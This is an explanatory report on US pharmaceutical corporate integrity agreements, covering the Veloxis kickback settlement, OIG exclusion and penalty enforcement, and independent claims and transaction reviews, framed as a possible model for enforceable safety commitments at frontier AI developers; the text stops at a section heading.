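# Pharmaceutical corporate integrity agreements as a model for enforceable compliance at AI developers

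## How a fraud case ends in a corporate integrity agreement

A corporate integrity agreement (CIA) is a contract between a company and the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The company takes on compliance duties, usually for five years, and OIG agrees not to seek the company's exclusion, which would bar federal health programs from paying for anything it supplies. The best-known of these programs are Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, and Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together for people on low incomes. Companies usually sign a CIA at the end of a fraud investigation, alongside a financial settlement with the Justice Department.

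Corporate integrity agreements impose outside reviewers, signed certifications and fixed penalties on a private company without a trial or a new statute. They are therefore a possible model for holding AI developers to their published safety commitments. The model's value depends first on how well the agreements have worked on drug companies.

### The law behind the cases

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one, liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Liability for causing a false claim matters most for drug companies, because they seldom bill Medicare themselves. A pharmacy or hospital submits the claim, and the manufacturer is liable if its misconduct made the claim false. A private person with evidence of fraud can sue on the government's behalf, in what is known as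 a qui tam or whistleblower suit, and collect a share of the recovery. Whistleblowers brought 491 of the 544 new health care matters under the Act in fiscal year 2017, according to *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

The Anti-Kickback Statute, which dates from 1972, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, solicit or receive anything of value in return for prescribing, buying or recommending something that a federal health program will pay for. A steak dinner or a consulting fee for work nobody did can count. Because the law has exceptions for ordinary business dealings, much of the argument in a case is over whether a payment was for a service or a prescription. If it was for a prescription, the resulting claim to the federal program is a false claim, even if the patient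 needed the drug.

Off-label promotion is another common source of drug cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the manufacturer may not market it for them. When a manufacturer does, Medicare and Medicaid can end up paying for uses they do not cover. The difference between an approved and an unapproved use can be small. For example, the FDA approved the transplant drug Envarsus XR in July 2015 for patients switching from a similar drug, and only in December 2018 for patients just starting treatment. Promoting it for new patients between those dates would have been off-label promotion.

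### Veloxis, from allegation to agreement

Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company owned by Japan's Asahi Kasei, got into trouble over kickbacks instead. Patients needed to take its drug, Envarsus, only once a day, but it cost $800 to $1,200 a month wholesale, compared with $200 to $400 for the twice-daily generic, and it struggled to gain market share.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Veloxis admitted courting the surgeons, kidney specialists and pharmacists who could make Envarsus a hospital's default treatment. It hosted them at "advisory board" retreats in Scottsdale and Vail, paid for some of their spouses, and paid them consulting fees for work they had not done. One dinner in West Hollywood cost more than $663 per person. Veloxis also admitted paying specialty pharmacies a monthly sum per patient, nominally for data and patient support,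 though typically nobody at the company looked at the data. The company already had written rules against some of this conduct. At the time of a 2020 retreat, its policy capped such meals at $125 per person and forbade payments for spouses. Employees got around the cap by falsely listing extra attendees on the expense report, and the chief executive approved falsified reports.

A whistleblower, suing through a company called Toulsor1, filed the allegation in federal court in Massachusetts on August 21, 2020. The Justice Department joined the case on June 29, 2026, to settle it. According to the settlement, the kickbacks continued until June 2023, almost three years after the suit began.

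*$46 Million Veloxis Settlement Yields Record Sunshine Penalty* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, breaks down the settlement that the Justice Department announced on August 10, 2026. Veloxis agreed to pay just over $46 million in total. Of that, $34.45 million resolves claims under the False Claims Act and its state equivalents, with $21.2 million going to the federal government and $13.2 million to the states. Veloxis also owes $1.55 million for hiding payments from Open Payments, the public database of what manufacturers give doctors, and a criminal penalty of $10.04 million. Restitution makes up $19.7 million of the False Claims Act money, so Veloxis is paying 1.75 times that amount. According to *Cooperation, Compliance, and Consequences*, from the law firm Mintz, settlements are usually for double damages, and companies that cooperate often get a multiple of 1.5.

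The criminal part is a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets set terms. Prosecutors charged Veloxis with one count of conspiracy to violate the Anti-Kickback Statute and put the charge on hold for three years (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, 2026). If Veloxis breaks the terms, it faces what the whistleblower's lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2026), call a "full-bore federal criminal case". Veloxis had handed over incriminating documents, dismissed the people responsible and obtained the chief executive's resignation. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ's $46M Veloxis Settlement Signals Deeper Scrutiny of Pharma Referral Arrangements* argues that this cooperation probably helped the company avoid an indictment or a guilty plea. Avoiding a conviction matters because the law requires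 OIG to exclude a company convicted of a crime related to the health programs.

Veloxis signed its five-year CIA as a separate contract with OIG, but paragraph 4 of the settlement links the two. In that paragraph, OIG gives up its option to exclude Veloxis over the admitted conduct in return for the payments and the company's promises in the CIA. One of those promises came due almost immediately, and on August 24 the new chief executive signed Veloxis' *Notice to Health Care Providers and Entities* (2026), a public letter that tells doctors about the settlement and gives them a number to call about questionable sales practices.

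### Two negotiations, and usually no admission

A company in this position bargains with two parts of the government at once. The Justice Department negotiates over money and criminal charges, while OIG negotiates over the CIA because it holds the power to exclude. (Hall Render's *Articles and Blogs* (2026) reported that HHS extended that power in October 2026 to the agency that runs Medicare.) Officials told GAO that the two offices share information as needed but negotiate separate agreements. OIG's negotiations usually take one to four months. They start from a template, and the company cannot bargain away certain terms, including annual reports and OIG's right of access.

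Whether OIG asks for a CIA depends on how much future risk it thinks the company poses. It judges that risk by the conduct itself, the company's behavior during the investigation, its efforts to improve and its compliance history. Among entities that settled with the Justice Department in fiscal years 2016 and 2017, OIG kept its exclusion power but asked for nothing further in 260 cases, and gave up the power in 42.

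A company can also refuse a CIA, in which case OIG places it on a "heightened scrutiny" list for ten years. Three organizations went onto the list in 2025, according to the law firm review Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review*, and in recent years large corporations, health systems and academic medical centers have chosen it over a CIA. Refusals are few, and the list's practical effect on these organizations remains unclear.

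Most companies that sign a CIA admit no liability. By the time OIG decides that a CIA is necessary, it has gathered evidence that would justify exclusion if a court accepted it, but no court has ruled. Veloxis is an exception, partly because its case was in the District of Massachusetts, which Mintz notes is one of a handful of federal districts that typically require factual admissions. Its deferred prosecution agreement required them too. The usual lack of admissions makes these cases harder to learn from, because a typical file contains an allegation and a list of duties but no agreed account of what the company did.

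### How a CIA differs from its neighbors

These instruments are easiest to tell apart by who can act when the company breaches them. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the criminal charge. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach. Under a CIA, OIG itself demands the penalties fixed in the agreement, and for a serious enough breach it can exclude the company from federal health care programs.

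Ordinary regulation applies to every company in a class, including those not suspected of wrongdoing, and stays in force until repealed. A CIA expires, and it technically binds only the company that signed it, as Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026) notes. Prosecutors also use more than one instrument in the same case. In 2017, the drug maker Aegerion agreed to a package of more than $35 million that combined a guilty plea, a deferred prosecution agreement and a civil settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Maker Aegerion Agrees to Plead Guilty*.

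The duties in a CIA are fairly standard. The table lists the main ones from HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Veloxis.

| Duty | What Veloxis must do |
|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Appoint an employee who reports to the chief executive or the board and has no legal, financial or sales role |
| Board oversight | Meet on compliance at least quarterly; adopt a signed resolution every year |
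| Board compliance expert | Hire an independent adviser to review the program in the first and fourth years |
| Management certifications | Have named managers certify each year that their departments comply |
| Policies and training | Write rules for sales, consulting and pharmacy contracts; train staff and board |
| Independent review organization | Choose and pay an outside firm to carry out set reviews; OIG can reject the choice |
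| Disclosure program | Give staff an anonymous channel; log each concern within three days; no retaliation |
| Reportable events | Tell OIG within 30 days of finding a probable violation of law |
| Reports to OIG | File an implementation report within 120 days, then one report a year |

Older agreements did not always contain the full set of terms. GAO reviewed 32 agreements from 2010 to 2017, including 23 CIAs. All 32 required an outside reviewer and training, but only 18 of the 23 CIAs gave the board specific duties and 12 required executives to certify. OIG also adds terms to fit the offense. Each year, for example, Veloxis must send compliance staff to at least 35 of its paid talks by doctors, or a tenth of them if that is more, and have monitors spend at least 20 full days riding along with field staff.

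Good behavior does not shorten the agreement's term. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* explain that OIG expects full compliance anyway, though a company that has proved itself can ask to do some reviews with its own staff. If the owners sell the company, the buyer takes on its duties under the agreement unless OIG agrees otherwise.

### From the 1990s to the 2026 template

OIG has used agreements of this kind since the 1990s, and in December 1997 it published criteria for deciding when to exclude a company. GAO describes two early designs that OIG had dropped by 2010. Under a Certification of Compliance Agreement, a company that already had a reasonable compliance program promised to maintain it for three years and certified each year that it had. OIG found the certifications hard to verify because they came without detailed reports. A Settlement Agreement with Integrity Provisions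 attached the company's duties to the Justice Department's settlement, so the department had to persuade a court that the company was in breach before anyone could enforce them, which was expensive. The CIA avoids both problems by requiring detailed annual reports and letting OIG demand penalties without first going to court. Anyone drafting an agreement for an AI developer would also have to decide how detailed the reports must be and whether penalties require going to court first.

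OIG also became more selective. In 2006 it began to pursue agreements only when damage to the health programs exceeded $100,000, with exceptions where patients were at risk. In 2014 it raised the threshold to $1 million for CIAs and $500,000 for integrity agreements, the shorter version for individual practitioners and small businesses. The number of agreements in force fell by 44% between 2006 and 2016.

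From July 2005 to July 2017, OIG signed 652 agreements of all types, about 50 a year. Of these, 619 accompanied a Justice Department settlement, and OIG obtained the other 33 on its own authority. Hospitals, nursing facilities and doctors' practices signed about half. Drug manufacturers signed only 37, or about 6%, but their settlements made up $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion total, an average of roughly $320 million per agreement, compared with $12 million for the rest. Whistleblowers started 31 of the 37 drug cases. The small number of drug company agreements limits the statistical evidence on whether they worked.

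Fewer CIAs have been signed each year since. Bass, Berry & Sims counts 28 new ones in 2022, 19 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The lowest annual figure in the period GAO covered was 37, though GAO also counted integrity agreements. No full count exists yet for 2026, but at least five companies had signed by early November. Kinex Medical signed in March and Veloxis in August. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists Modern Nuclear and Recovery Center of USA among its May entries. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements* gives November 5 as the effective date of the agreement with Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company.

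OIG presented a new template at a compliance conference on April 30, 2026, using the Kinex agreement as its example. The template keeps the seven elements of a compliance program that have long been the basis of OIG's guidance. Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* highlights one of the additions, a duty to report on the company's use of generative AI.

In the AI industry, the counterpart of the drug manufacturer would be a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Such a developer typically publishes a safety framework, which describes how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set threshold. An agreement modeled on a CIA would turn some of those statements into duties, and someone outside the company could check compliance and penalize breaches.

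## Exclusion and the penalties for breach

OIG has collected little in fines from companies that break their CIAs, and most of the companies it has excluded for breach have been small health care providers. It is less clear whether OIG could credibly threaten a large drug company with exclusion.

### Mandatory and permissive exclusion

An excluded company can still sell its products, but federal health programs will not pay for them. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Waivers and Effect of Exclusion*, this bar extends to the private insurance plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Exclusion can end an individual's career in health care, because federal health programs will not pay for anything an excluded doctor orders or prescribes, and an employer who hires an excluded person risks a fine.

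HHS-OIG's *Background Information & Exclusion Authorities* lists the convictions that trigger mandatory exclusion: crimes related to Medicare, Medicaid and other state health programs, patient abuse or neglect, and felonies involving other health care fraud or controlled substances. OIG must exclude the offender for at least five years after a first conviction, at least ten after a second, and permanently after a third. OIG has no choice once a court convicts, but prosecutors can avoid mandatory exclusion by charging an offense that does not require it or, as with Veloxis, by deferring the prosecution.

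OIG decides whether to impose a permissive exclusion. The grounds include losing a medical license, providing substandard care and refusing investigators immediate access. OIG bases most CIAs on section 1128(b)(7) of the Social Security Act, which covers fraud and kickbacks, requires no conviction and sets no minimum term. Most exclusions take effect before any hearing, but a company facing exclusion under (b)(7) can keep billing until an HHS administrative law judge has heard its case. It can then appeal to the department's appeals board and to a federal court. A CIA therefore benefits OIG as well as the company, because the company takes on duties immediately and OIG does not have to prove the fraud.

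Drug manufacturers have faced the threat of exclusion only since 1998. In about 2012, a group of lawyers published a critique of the exclusion system on the legal website Mondaq. They trace the power to 1965, when Congress applied it to facilities such as hospitals. Congress added physicians in 1977. For the next two decades, HHS applied exclusion only to those who billed federal health programs directly. It then extended the rules to drug and device makers by regulation, without a new statute.

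### How OIG chooses a response

OIG places each company that settles a fraud case on a risk scale. The table lists the levels from highest to lowest, with 2022 counts from HHS-OIG's *Fraud Risk and Heightened Scrutiny*.

| Response | When OIG uses it | Cases in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The company poses the highest risk | 11 |
| Heightened scrutiny | OIG wanted a CIA and the company refused | 1 |
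| CIA | The company needs oversight and accepts it | 37 |
| No further action | The risk is lower; OIG keeps its power to exclude | 193 |
| Release without duties | The company reported its own conduct and cooperated | 6 |

OIG took no further action in 78% of these cases and excluded in about 4%. (The 37 probably include the shorter integrity agreements, since Bass, Berry & Sims counted only 28 new CIAs that year.)

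OIG issued the current criteria behind the scale in April 2016. They fall into four groups (conduct, cooperation, improvement and past compliance) and are not binding on OIG. Officials told GAO that they give the criteria no fixed weights. A single criterion, such as egregious harm to patients, can be enough for exclusion, and so can a large financial loss even if little else counts against the company. From fiscal year 2011 until GAO's 2018 review, OIG used its permissive power to exclude 65 entities that had also settled with the Justice Department.

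OIG usually places a company that refuses a CIA under heightened scrutiny instead of excluding it, even though companies are supposed to need a CIA to avoid exclusion. It publishes the names of companies that refused a CIA in settlements finalized since October 2018, according to HHS-OIG's *Fraud Risk Indicator*, and it can audit them or ask Medicare to review their claims. The University of Colorado's health system, UCHealth, turned down a CIA in 2024 after paying $23 million to settle allegations that it knowingly used improper billing codes for emergency visits. OIG reserved the right to exclude UCHealth over that conduct but put it on the list instead, according to Mintz (2025). GAO counted 11 such cases in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. Companies can see from these cases that they may be able to refuse a CIA without being excluded.

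### From a late report to an exclusion letter

Once a CIA is in force, OIG assigns a staff attorney or analyst as its monitor. The most common breach is a late report. Every two weeks an OIG official reviews a list of companies whose reports are more than 14 days overdue, and OIG usually starts by contacting the company. Monitors also tend to ask for missing documents before they consider a penalty.

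If the company still does not respond after some weeks, OIG sends a letter demanding stipulated penalties, the sums that the agreement fixes for each type of failure. GAO reported in 2018 that these ranged from $1,000 to $50,000 per violation. A late annual report cost $2,500 a day under a CIA and $1,500 a day under an integrity agreement. OIG raised the penalty for each false certification from $5,000 to $50,000 in about 2012 or 2013, to signal how seriously it took false certifications. It had not changed the other amounts for many years.

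The company cannot negotiate these amounts, and they do not rise with its size. At $2,500 a day, one unmet duty costs $912,500 a year, which could bankrupt a local ambulance service but would barely affect a large drug company. The drug-company settlements in GAO's data averaged about $320 million, which a single daily penalty would take about 350 years to reach.

A company that receives a demand letter has ten days to fix the problem and pay, or to request a hearing, according to an administrative law judge's decision in *Friendship Home Healthcare, Inc., et. al* (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, 2019). At the hearing, the judge may consider only whether the company complied fully and on time, and how long any failure lasted. The company must prove that it complied. It cannot win by arguing that the original fraud case was weak or that the penalty is out of proportion to the harm.

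OIG can exclude a company that materially breaches its agreement. Material breaches include repeated or flagrant violations and failure to report a reportable event, correct a problem, make a refund, hire an independent review organization, or respond to a demand letter. OIG sends a notice of material breach and intent to exclude, considers any reply, and can then send an exclusion letter. An official told GAO that companies are unlikely to fix the problem at this stage. Because the breach is itself a ground for exclusion, OIG does not have to prove the fraud that led to the agreement.

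The whole process can be quick for a small company. OIG demanded $25,000 from Tri-County Ambulance of Indiana in November 2018 over a missing annual report. The company neither paid nor asked for a hearing. OIG sent a notice of material breach in January 2019, and a five-year exclusion took effect on April 3.

HHS-OIG's 2026 agreement with Veloxis keeps the same sequence of demand letter, notice and review. Its penalty terms also outlast the agreement's five-year term, giving OIG at least 120 days after receiving the final annual report to act on a late breach. Veloxis can request an extension as late as one day before a deadline, whereas a 2015 agreement required five days' notice.

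OIG can begin enforcing a CIA with a letter, whereas it had to enforce its older Settlement Agreements with Integrity Provisions through the Justice Department and a court. That process might be worthwhile for a serious fraud, but it makes little sense for a late report, because legal fees could easily exceed the penalty.

### What OIG has collected, and from whom

For the 652 agreements signed between July 2005 and July 2017, GAO found 41 letters demanding stipulated penalties, with no more than seven in any year. The demands ranged from $1,000 to just over $3 million, with a median of $18,000. OIG collected about $5.4 million in total, less than 0.03% of the $19.2 billion that the companies and individuals under these agreements had paid in settlements.

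Kindred Healthcare alone paid more than half of the $5.4 million. It paid $3,073,961.98 in 2016 because it had not corrected billing practices that led Medicare to overpay for hospice care. The reviews required by its agreement and OIG's visits to its facilities had exposed the errors.

OIG also sent ten notices of material breach, but these concerned only six agreements, and five went to the same dental chain. It excluded four entities, none of them a drug manufacturer: the dental chain, a medical equipment supplier, a practice management company and a medical group practice.

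GAO did not name everyone who received a demand letter. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement*, a list of penalties and exclusions from 2013 to January 2021, supplies much of the missing detail, but it includes no drug manufacturer either. The dialysis company DaVita paid $450,000. Broward Health, a Florida hospital district, paid $690,000 for several failures, including missing anti-kickback policies and staff training. The software company eClinicalWorks paid $132,500 for reporting patient safety issues late. A Florida sleep laboratory paid only $5,000 for failing to disclose two probable violations of the Anti-Kickback Statute, the kind of conduct CIAs exist to prevent.

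The drug companies may be absent because they comply. OIG officials told GAO that most entities do, and a large manufacturer has the staff to file reports on time. But OIG may also have missed breaches or resolved them informally. Its staff made site visits under only 155 of the 652 agreements. The enforcement figures don't show which explanation is right. They are also a poor measure of whether a company has stopped breaking the law, because stipulated penalties are mostly for failures to carry out the compliance program.

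### Three exclusions

Friendship Home Healthcare, a group of home nursing companies in Tennessee, shows how long OIG may wait. A whistleblower accused Friendship of using unauthorized staff and false documents. Friendship settled for $6.5 million and signed a five-year CIA that took effect on June 1, 2015. OIG found multiple deficiencies in its first claims review and in December 2016 gave it 30 days to submit a proper one. Friendship did not do so until November 2017. In the second year's review, the outside reviewer rejected 98% of the sampled Medicare claims. By October 2018 Friendship owed the programs $1.93 million in overpayments from three annual reviews, including amounts the reviewer had extrapolated from samples.

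Friendship had 30 days to repay each year's overpayment and repaid none. In November 2018 OIG demanded $1,322,500 in penalties. It had counted 324 days of delay on the first debt, 228 on the second and five on the third, which at $2,500 a day would have come to $1,392,500. Friendship replied that it was trying to sell the business and would repay the money from the proceeds. The judge ruled that inability to pay was no excuse under the agreement, and that OIG had not lost its right to penalties through its "extreme forbearance."

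Friendship appealed, arguing that it should pay only one daily penalty at a time. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board disagreed in *Friendship Home Healthcare, Inc., et al* (2020), reasoning that if penalties could not overlap, a company already in breach would have little incentive to meet its next obligation. The decision came on June 1, 2020, exactly five years after the agreement took effect. The owners, Grace and Theophilus Egbujor, still did not pay, and OIG excluded them for five years starting January 20, 2021. The exclusion came more than two years after the demand letter, even though the debts were undisputed.

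CSHM, a much larger company, ran a national chain of clinics, formerly called Small Smiles, that mainly treated children on Medicaid. It signed its CIA after a $24 million settlement in 2010 over unnecessary dental procedures. From March 2012 to January 2014, OIG sent it five notices of material breach. The company had failed to report serious problems with the quality of care, keep a proper log of staff concerns, carry out required training or refund overpayments. It had also submitted false certifications from employees. OIG issued a notice of exclusion in March 2014, and the five-year exclusion began that September.

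The most recent case is Oglethorpe, a Florida-based operator of psychiatric hospitals. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Oglethorpe, Inc* records the company's first settlement, for $10.25 million, over alleged kickbacks to patients and unnecessary admissions. Oglethorpe signed a CIA in January 2021. In 2021 and 2022, its own consultants found that Medicare had overpaid three of its Ohio facilities for patients who did not qualify for inpatient psychiatric care. According to the government, the company and its executives knowingly kept the money. A nurse filed a whistleblower suit in May 2022, and three former managers, including the chief fiscal officer, later joined her.

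In May 2026, the Department of Justice's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M* announced a settlement and a ten-year exclusion starting that July. The exclusion also covers the founder, Robert Cohen; the chief executive, John Picciano; and the chief operating officer, James O'Shea. According to the settlement published by the department, they agreed to the exclusion on July 31, 2025, almost a year before it was due to begin. The defendants, who admitted no liability, are paying $32 million, of which $10.2 million is restitution. The total is about 3.1 times the restitution, compared with 1.75 times for Veloxis.

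CSHM and Oglethorpe both signed voluntary exclusion agreements in which they gave up their right to appeal, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026). Such agreements are not fully voluntary, but they spare OIG the kind of litigation it had with Friendship.

Reviewers had calculated how much Friendship and Oglethorpe owed, and the debt remained unpaid. OIG would rarely have such simple evidence against a drug manufacturer. It would more likely have to argue about whether a consulting fee was genuine or whether a sales pitch was improper.

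### Whether OIG could exclude a large drug maker

The argument that a large drug maker is too important to exclude is based on the effect on patients. If OIG excludes a hospital, most patients can find another one, but some medicines have no equivalent, and excluding the manufacturer could cut off people on Medicare and Medicaid across the country. Mandatory exclusion would also cover the whole company, including products that had nothing to do with the crime. A critique by lawyers, published on Mondaq, states that exclusion of drug and device companies "virtually never happens", and that those excluded did not have significant market shares.

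The exclusion rules provide only limited relief for patients. The programs may still pay for products ordered before an exclusion and delivered within 30 days of its start, and for certain emergency items. OIG can also waive an exclusion if the official who runs a health program requests it. For a permissive exclusion, OIG must find that excluding the company would not be in the public interest. For most mandatory exclusions, the excluded party must be the sole community physician or the only source of essential specialized services in a community, criteria that fit a rural hospital better than the maker of a cancer drug.

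Prosecutors can avoid forcing a parent company's exclusion by convicting a subsidiary instead. In September 2009, Pfizer agreed to a $2.3 billion resolution over the marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. Its subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn Company pleaded guilty to a felony, while Pfizer signed a CIA, one of several in its history. Pfizer thus avoided a conviction that could have required OIG to exclude it. Other large manufacturers could reasonably conclude that the government would also try to keep them in the programs.

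The critique argues that the threat of exclusion works even though carrying it out would damage a federal program, because exclusion would destroy the company and no rational company will take that risk. As a result, it argues, the government has too much bargaining power, and companies settle weak cases that a court ought to test. One of its examples is TAP Pharmaceutical Products, which paid $875 million over free drug samples that doctors billed to the government. A jury later acquitted all eight employees whose cases it considered.

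The acquittals do not prove that TAP was innocent, since a jury can doubt an individual's guilt without clearing the company. Another of the lawyers' examples, Stryker Biotech, fits their argument less well because the company did go to trial, on felony charges over off-label promotion. The prosecution collapsed before its first witness had finished testifying, and the company pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor instead. Stryker Biotech was a subsidiary, which may have made the risk of a trial easier for its parent to accept.

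The critique is most convincing about the period before a company signs, when a conviction can trigger exclusion automatically, regardless of how OIG views the harm to patients. After the company signs, OIG decides whether to exclude it for a breach and has to weigh that harm each time. A large drug maker therefore has good reason to fear an indictment and agree to a CIA, but less reason to fear that OIG will exclude it for carrying out the agreement badly. The CSHM case shows that serving vulnerable patients does not protect a company from exclusion, but children can find another dentist more easily than patients can replace a unique drug.

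OIG can reduce the harm to patients by excluding people instead of companies. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, which marketed the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misdemeanor misbranding. Prosecutors relied on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which executives can be guilty of a food and drug offense they did not know about if they had the authority to prevent it. OIG then excluded all three, and they sued. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the law allowed their exclusion but sent the case back because HHS had not adequately justified the 12-year term.

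The critique objects that excluding people without proof of fault is unfair and could drive capable managers out of the industry. OIG itself hesitated in 2011, when it considered excluding Howard Solomon, the chief executive of Forest Laboratories, after the company pleaded guilty to crimes involving the distribution and promotion of its drugs. Prosecutors had not charged him or suggested that he knew of the conduct, and OIG dropped the matter after four months. The objection is weaker where an executive personally took part in a breach. The government alleged that Oglethorpe's three executives had directed the reviews that found the overpayments and then helped keep the money.

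Another option is to exclude a subsidiary, if it has a real business to lose and patients can do without its products. If patients need the products, OIG can press for a sale, which keeps them on the market under a different owner. In 2010 the device maker Synthes agreed to sell the assets of its subsidiary Norian after a criminal case over the unlawful testing of a bone cement. However, a sale depends on finding a buyer, and a CIA normally binds the buyer too. Friendship's prospective buyer wanted a release from the whole agreement, OIG did not grant one, and the sale fell through.

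## Outside reviewers and monitors

OIG can punish only the breaches it finds out about. Most of what it knows about a company under a CIA comes from the company and from an outside firm that the company chooses and pays.

### Four roles with one name

People use the word "monitor" for at least four roles. The most common is the independent review organization (IRO), an accounting firm, law firm or consultancy that carries out the reviews listed in the agreement. GAO counted 173 IROs in OIG's database, from small regional consultancies to national accounting firms. The busiest IRO had worked under 26 agreements.

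A quality monitor is an outside expert whom OIG selects and the company pays. OIG uses quality monitors when fraud has affected patient care, so the monitors look at how a provider treats patients as well as how it bills. For example, OIG's 2017 agreement with the nursing home operator Health Services Management required the company to consult its monitor, nurses and aides about staffing at each home.

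The OIG attorney or analyst who oversees each agreement is a monitor too, and reads the company's reports, answers its questions and sometimes visits.

The fourth kind of monitor works under a deferred prosecution agreement and reports to prosecutors instead of OIG. The company usually proposes candidates, and the Justice Department accepts or rejects them. Many of these agreements have no monitor. In 2012 a Pfizer subsidiary settled a foreign bribery case with a two-year agreement, and Pfizer announced that the authorities had agreed a monitor was unnecessary. *Pfizer's FCPA Settlement Provides a Lesson* (2012) attributes this to improvements in Pfizer's compliance program, which was by then also under a CIA.

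| Role | Who selects | Who pays | What they may see | Who gets the report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review organization | Company; OIG can reject | Company | Records and staff needed for the set reviews | Company, which sends OIG a full copy | Not routinely |
| Quality monitor | OIG | Company | Sites, staff and records | OIG and the company | Not routinely |
| OIG staff monitor | OIG | Government | Sites and records; staff who agree to an interview | OIG | Not routinely |
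| Monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, usually from the company's candidates | Company | Whatever the agreement allows, often a great deal | Prosecutors and the company | Usually confidential |

Members of the public can request an IRO's report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the company can mark parts of it as trade secrets or confidential business information. OIG tries to warn the company before releasing those parts. OIG does post penalties, material breaches and reportable events on its website, so outsiders can learn that it fined a company without seeing the review that led to the fine.

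### How a claims review works

Hospitals, laboratories and doctors bill the federal health programs directly, so an IRO can check their bills. Under HHS-OIG's September 2025 agreement with Patient Choice Laboratories of Indiana, for example, the reviewer examines claims that Medicare has already paid. It checks whether each test was medically necessary and properly documented, and whether the laboratory coded and billed it correctly.

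HHS-OIG's published guidance describes the method that most current CIAs use. The reviewer numbers all paid claims in the period and draws 100 at random. Someone with a national coding certification checks the codes, and a nurse or doctor judges whether the care was necessary. If the company cannot find a claim's records, the whole payment counts as an error, and the company cannot substitute another claim.

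Suppose Medicare paid $20,000 for the 100 claims and the reviewer concludes that the correct amount was $18,800. The error rate is the overpayment divided by the amount paid, or $1,200 / $20,000 = 6%. The average overpayment is $12 per claim. If Medicare paid the laboratory for 40,000 claims in the same period, the best estimate of the total overpayment is 40,000 × $12 = $480,000.

The laboratory must repay the $1,200 within 60 days. The reviewer must also report the $480,000 estimate, but the laboratory decides whether Medicare's rules require it to repay that amount or to take another step first, such as sampling more claims. It has a reason to decide honestly, because knowingly keeping an overpayment can lead to another False Claims Act case, as it did for Oglethorpe.

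Under some older CIAs, the reviewer started with 50 claims and drew a larger sample if the error rate was 5% or more. The company then had to repay the total estimated from the larger sample. The current method has no such threshold, so the company has to address every error, but it has more say over repaying an estimated total.

The reviewer also traces each overpaid claim back through the billing process to find the step that failed, so the company can fix it. An employee may have chosen the wrong code or mistyped the right one, or the billing software may have converted the code into a different one.

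A random sample of 100 claims will probably reveal a common error but can easily miss a rare one. If 5% of a large number of claims are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 37%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad claim in the sample, which is harder if someone has falsified the medical record.

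When software causes errors, it can make more sense to examine the software itself. The wound care company Vohra agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million to settle fraud allegations. The government alleged that pre-programmed features in Vohra's electronic health records restricted doctors' clinical decisions and minimized their documentation. According to the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and Its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, Vohra must hire an independent review organization to review its health information systems as well as its claims. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026) calls the software review a novel provision.

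### How a drug company's review works

A drug manufacturer's reviewer examines how the company promotes its drugs and whom it pays, because there are few claims to sample. HHS-OIG's 2026 agreement with Veloxis requires two kinds of review.

In the systems review, the IRO examines Veloxis's policies and procedures in 21 areas, including how sales staff handle questions about unapproved uses, which doctors receive free samples, and whether bonuses encourage improper selling. The IRO conducts this review in the first and fourth years, and in any other year when Veloxis makes a material change. It reports weaknesses and recommends improvements. A systems review can establish that Veloxis has sensible rules, but employees may still evade them, as they did the company's old cap on meals.

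The annual transactions review tests whether people follow the rules. One part covers call plans, the lists of doctors and institutions that sales staff are supposed to visit. The IRO picks 50 names from each plan and checks them against the company's own criteria, such as medical specialty. If a transplant drug's call plan included many doctors who never treat transplant patients, the company might be promoting the drug for unapproved uses.

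Another part covers payments to doctors and health care institutions. In the first year the IRO reviews 70 paid engagements:

- 45 speaker programs
- 10 one-to-one commercial or medical engagements
- 5 advisory board activities
- 5 steering committee activities
- 5 others chosen at random

For each one, the IRO checks for a written contract and a fee based on preset rates, which must come from an independent estimate of fair market value. It checks whether Veloxis budgeted for the work, approved it under its own policies and recorded a business need for it beforehand. It looks for evidence that the doctor did the work and that Veloxis used it for the stated purpose. It also compares the total payments to each doctor for the year with the company's annual cap. These checks target the sham consulting that Veloxis admitted.

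OIG controls more of the review after the first year. It decides how many engagements of each type the IRO will examine, up to 70 or 20% of the total, whichever is larger. It also picks five of the company's own compliance audits for the IRO to evaluate. In any year it can add up to three more topics, and the plan for reviewing them needs OIG's approval. Veloxis may ask to have its own auditors cover these topics, with the IRO checking their work.

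The transactions review's weakness is that it relies heavily on documents. A company could write a plausible business case for a retreat, pay doctors the approved rate and file their comments afterward, even if the real purpose was to reward them for prescribing. The review might also miss an invented name on an expense report if the same name is on the attendance list.

### Monitoring sales staff and speaker events

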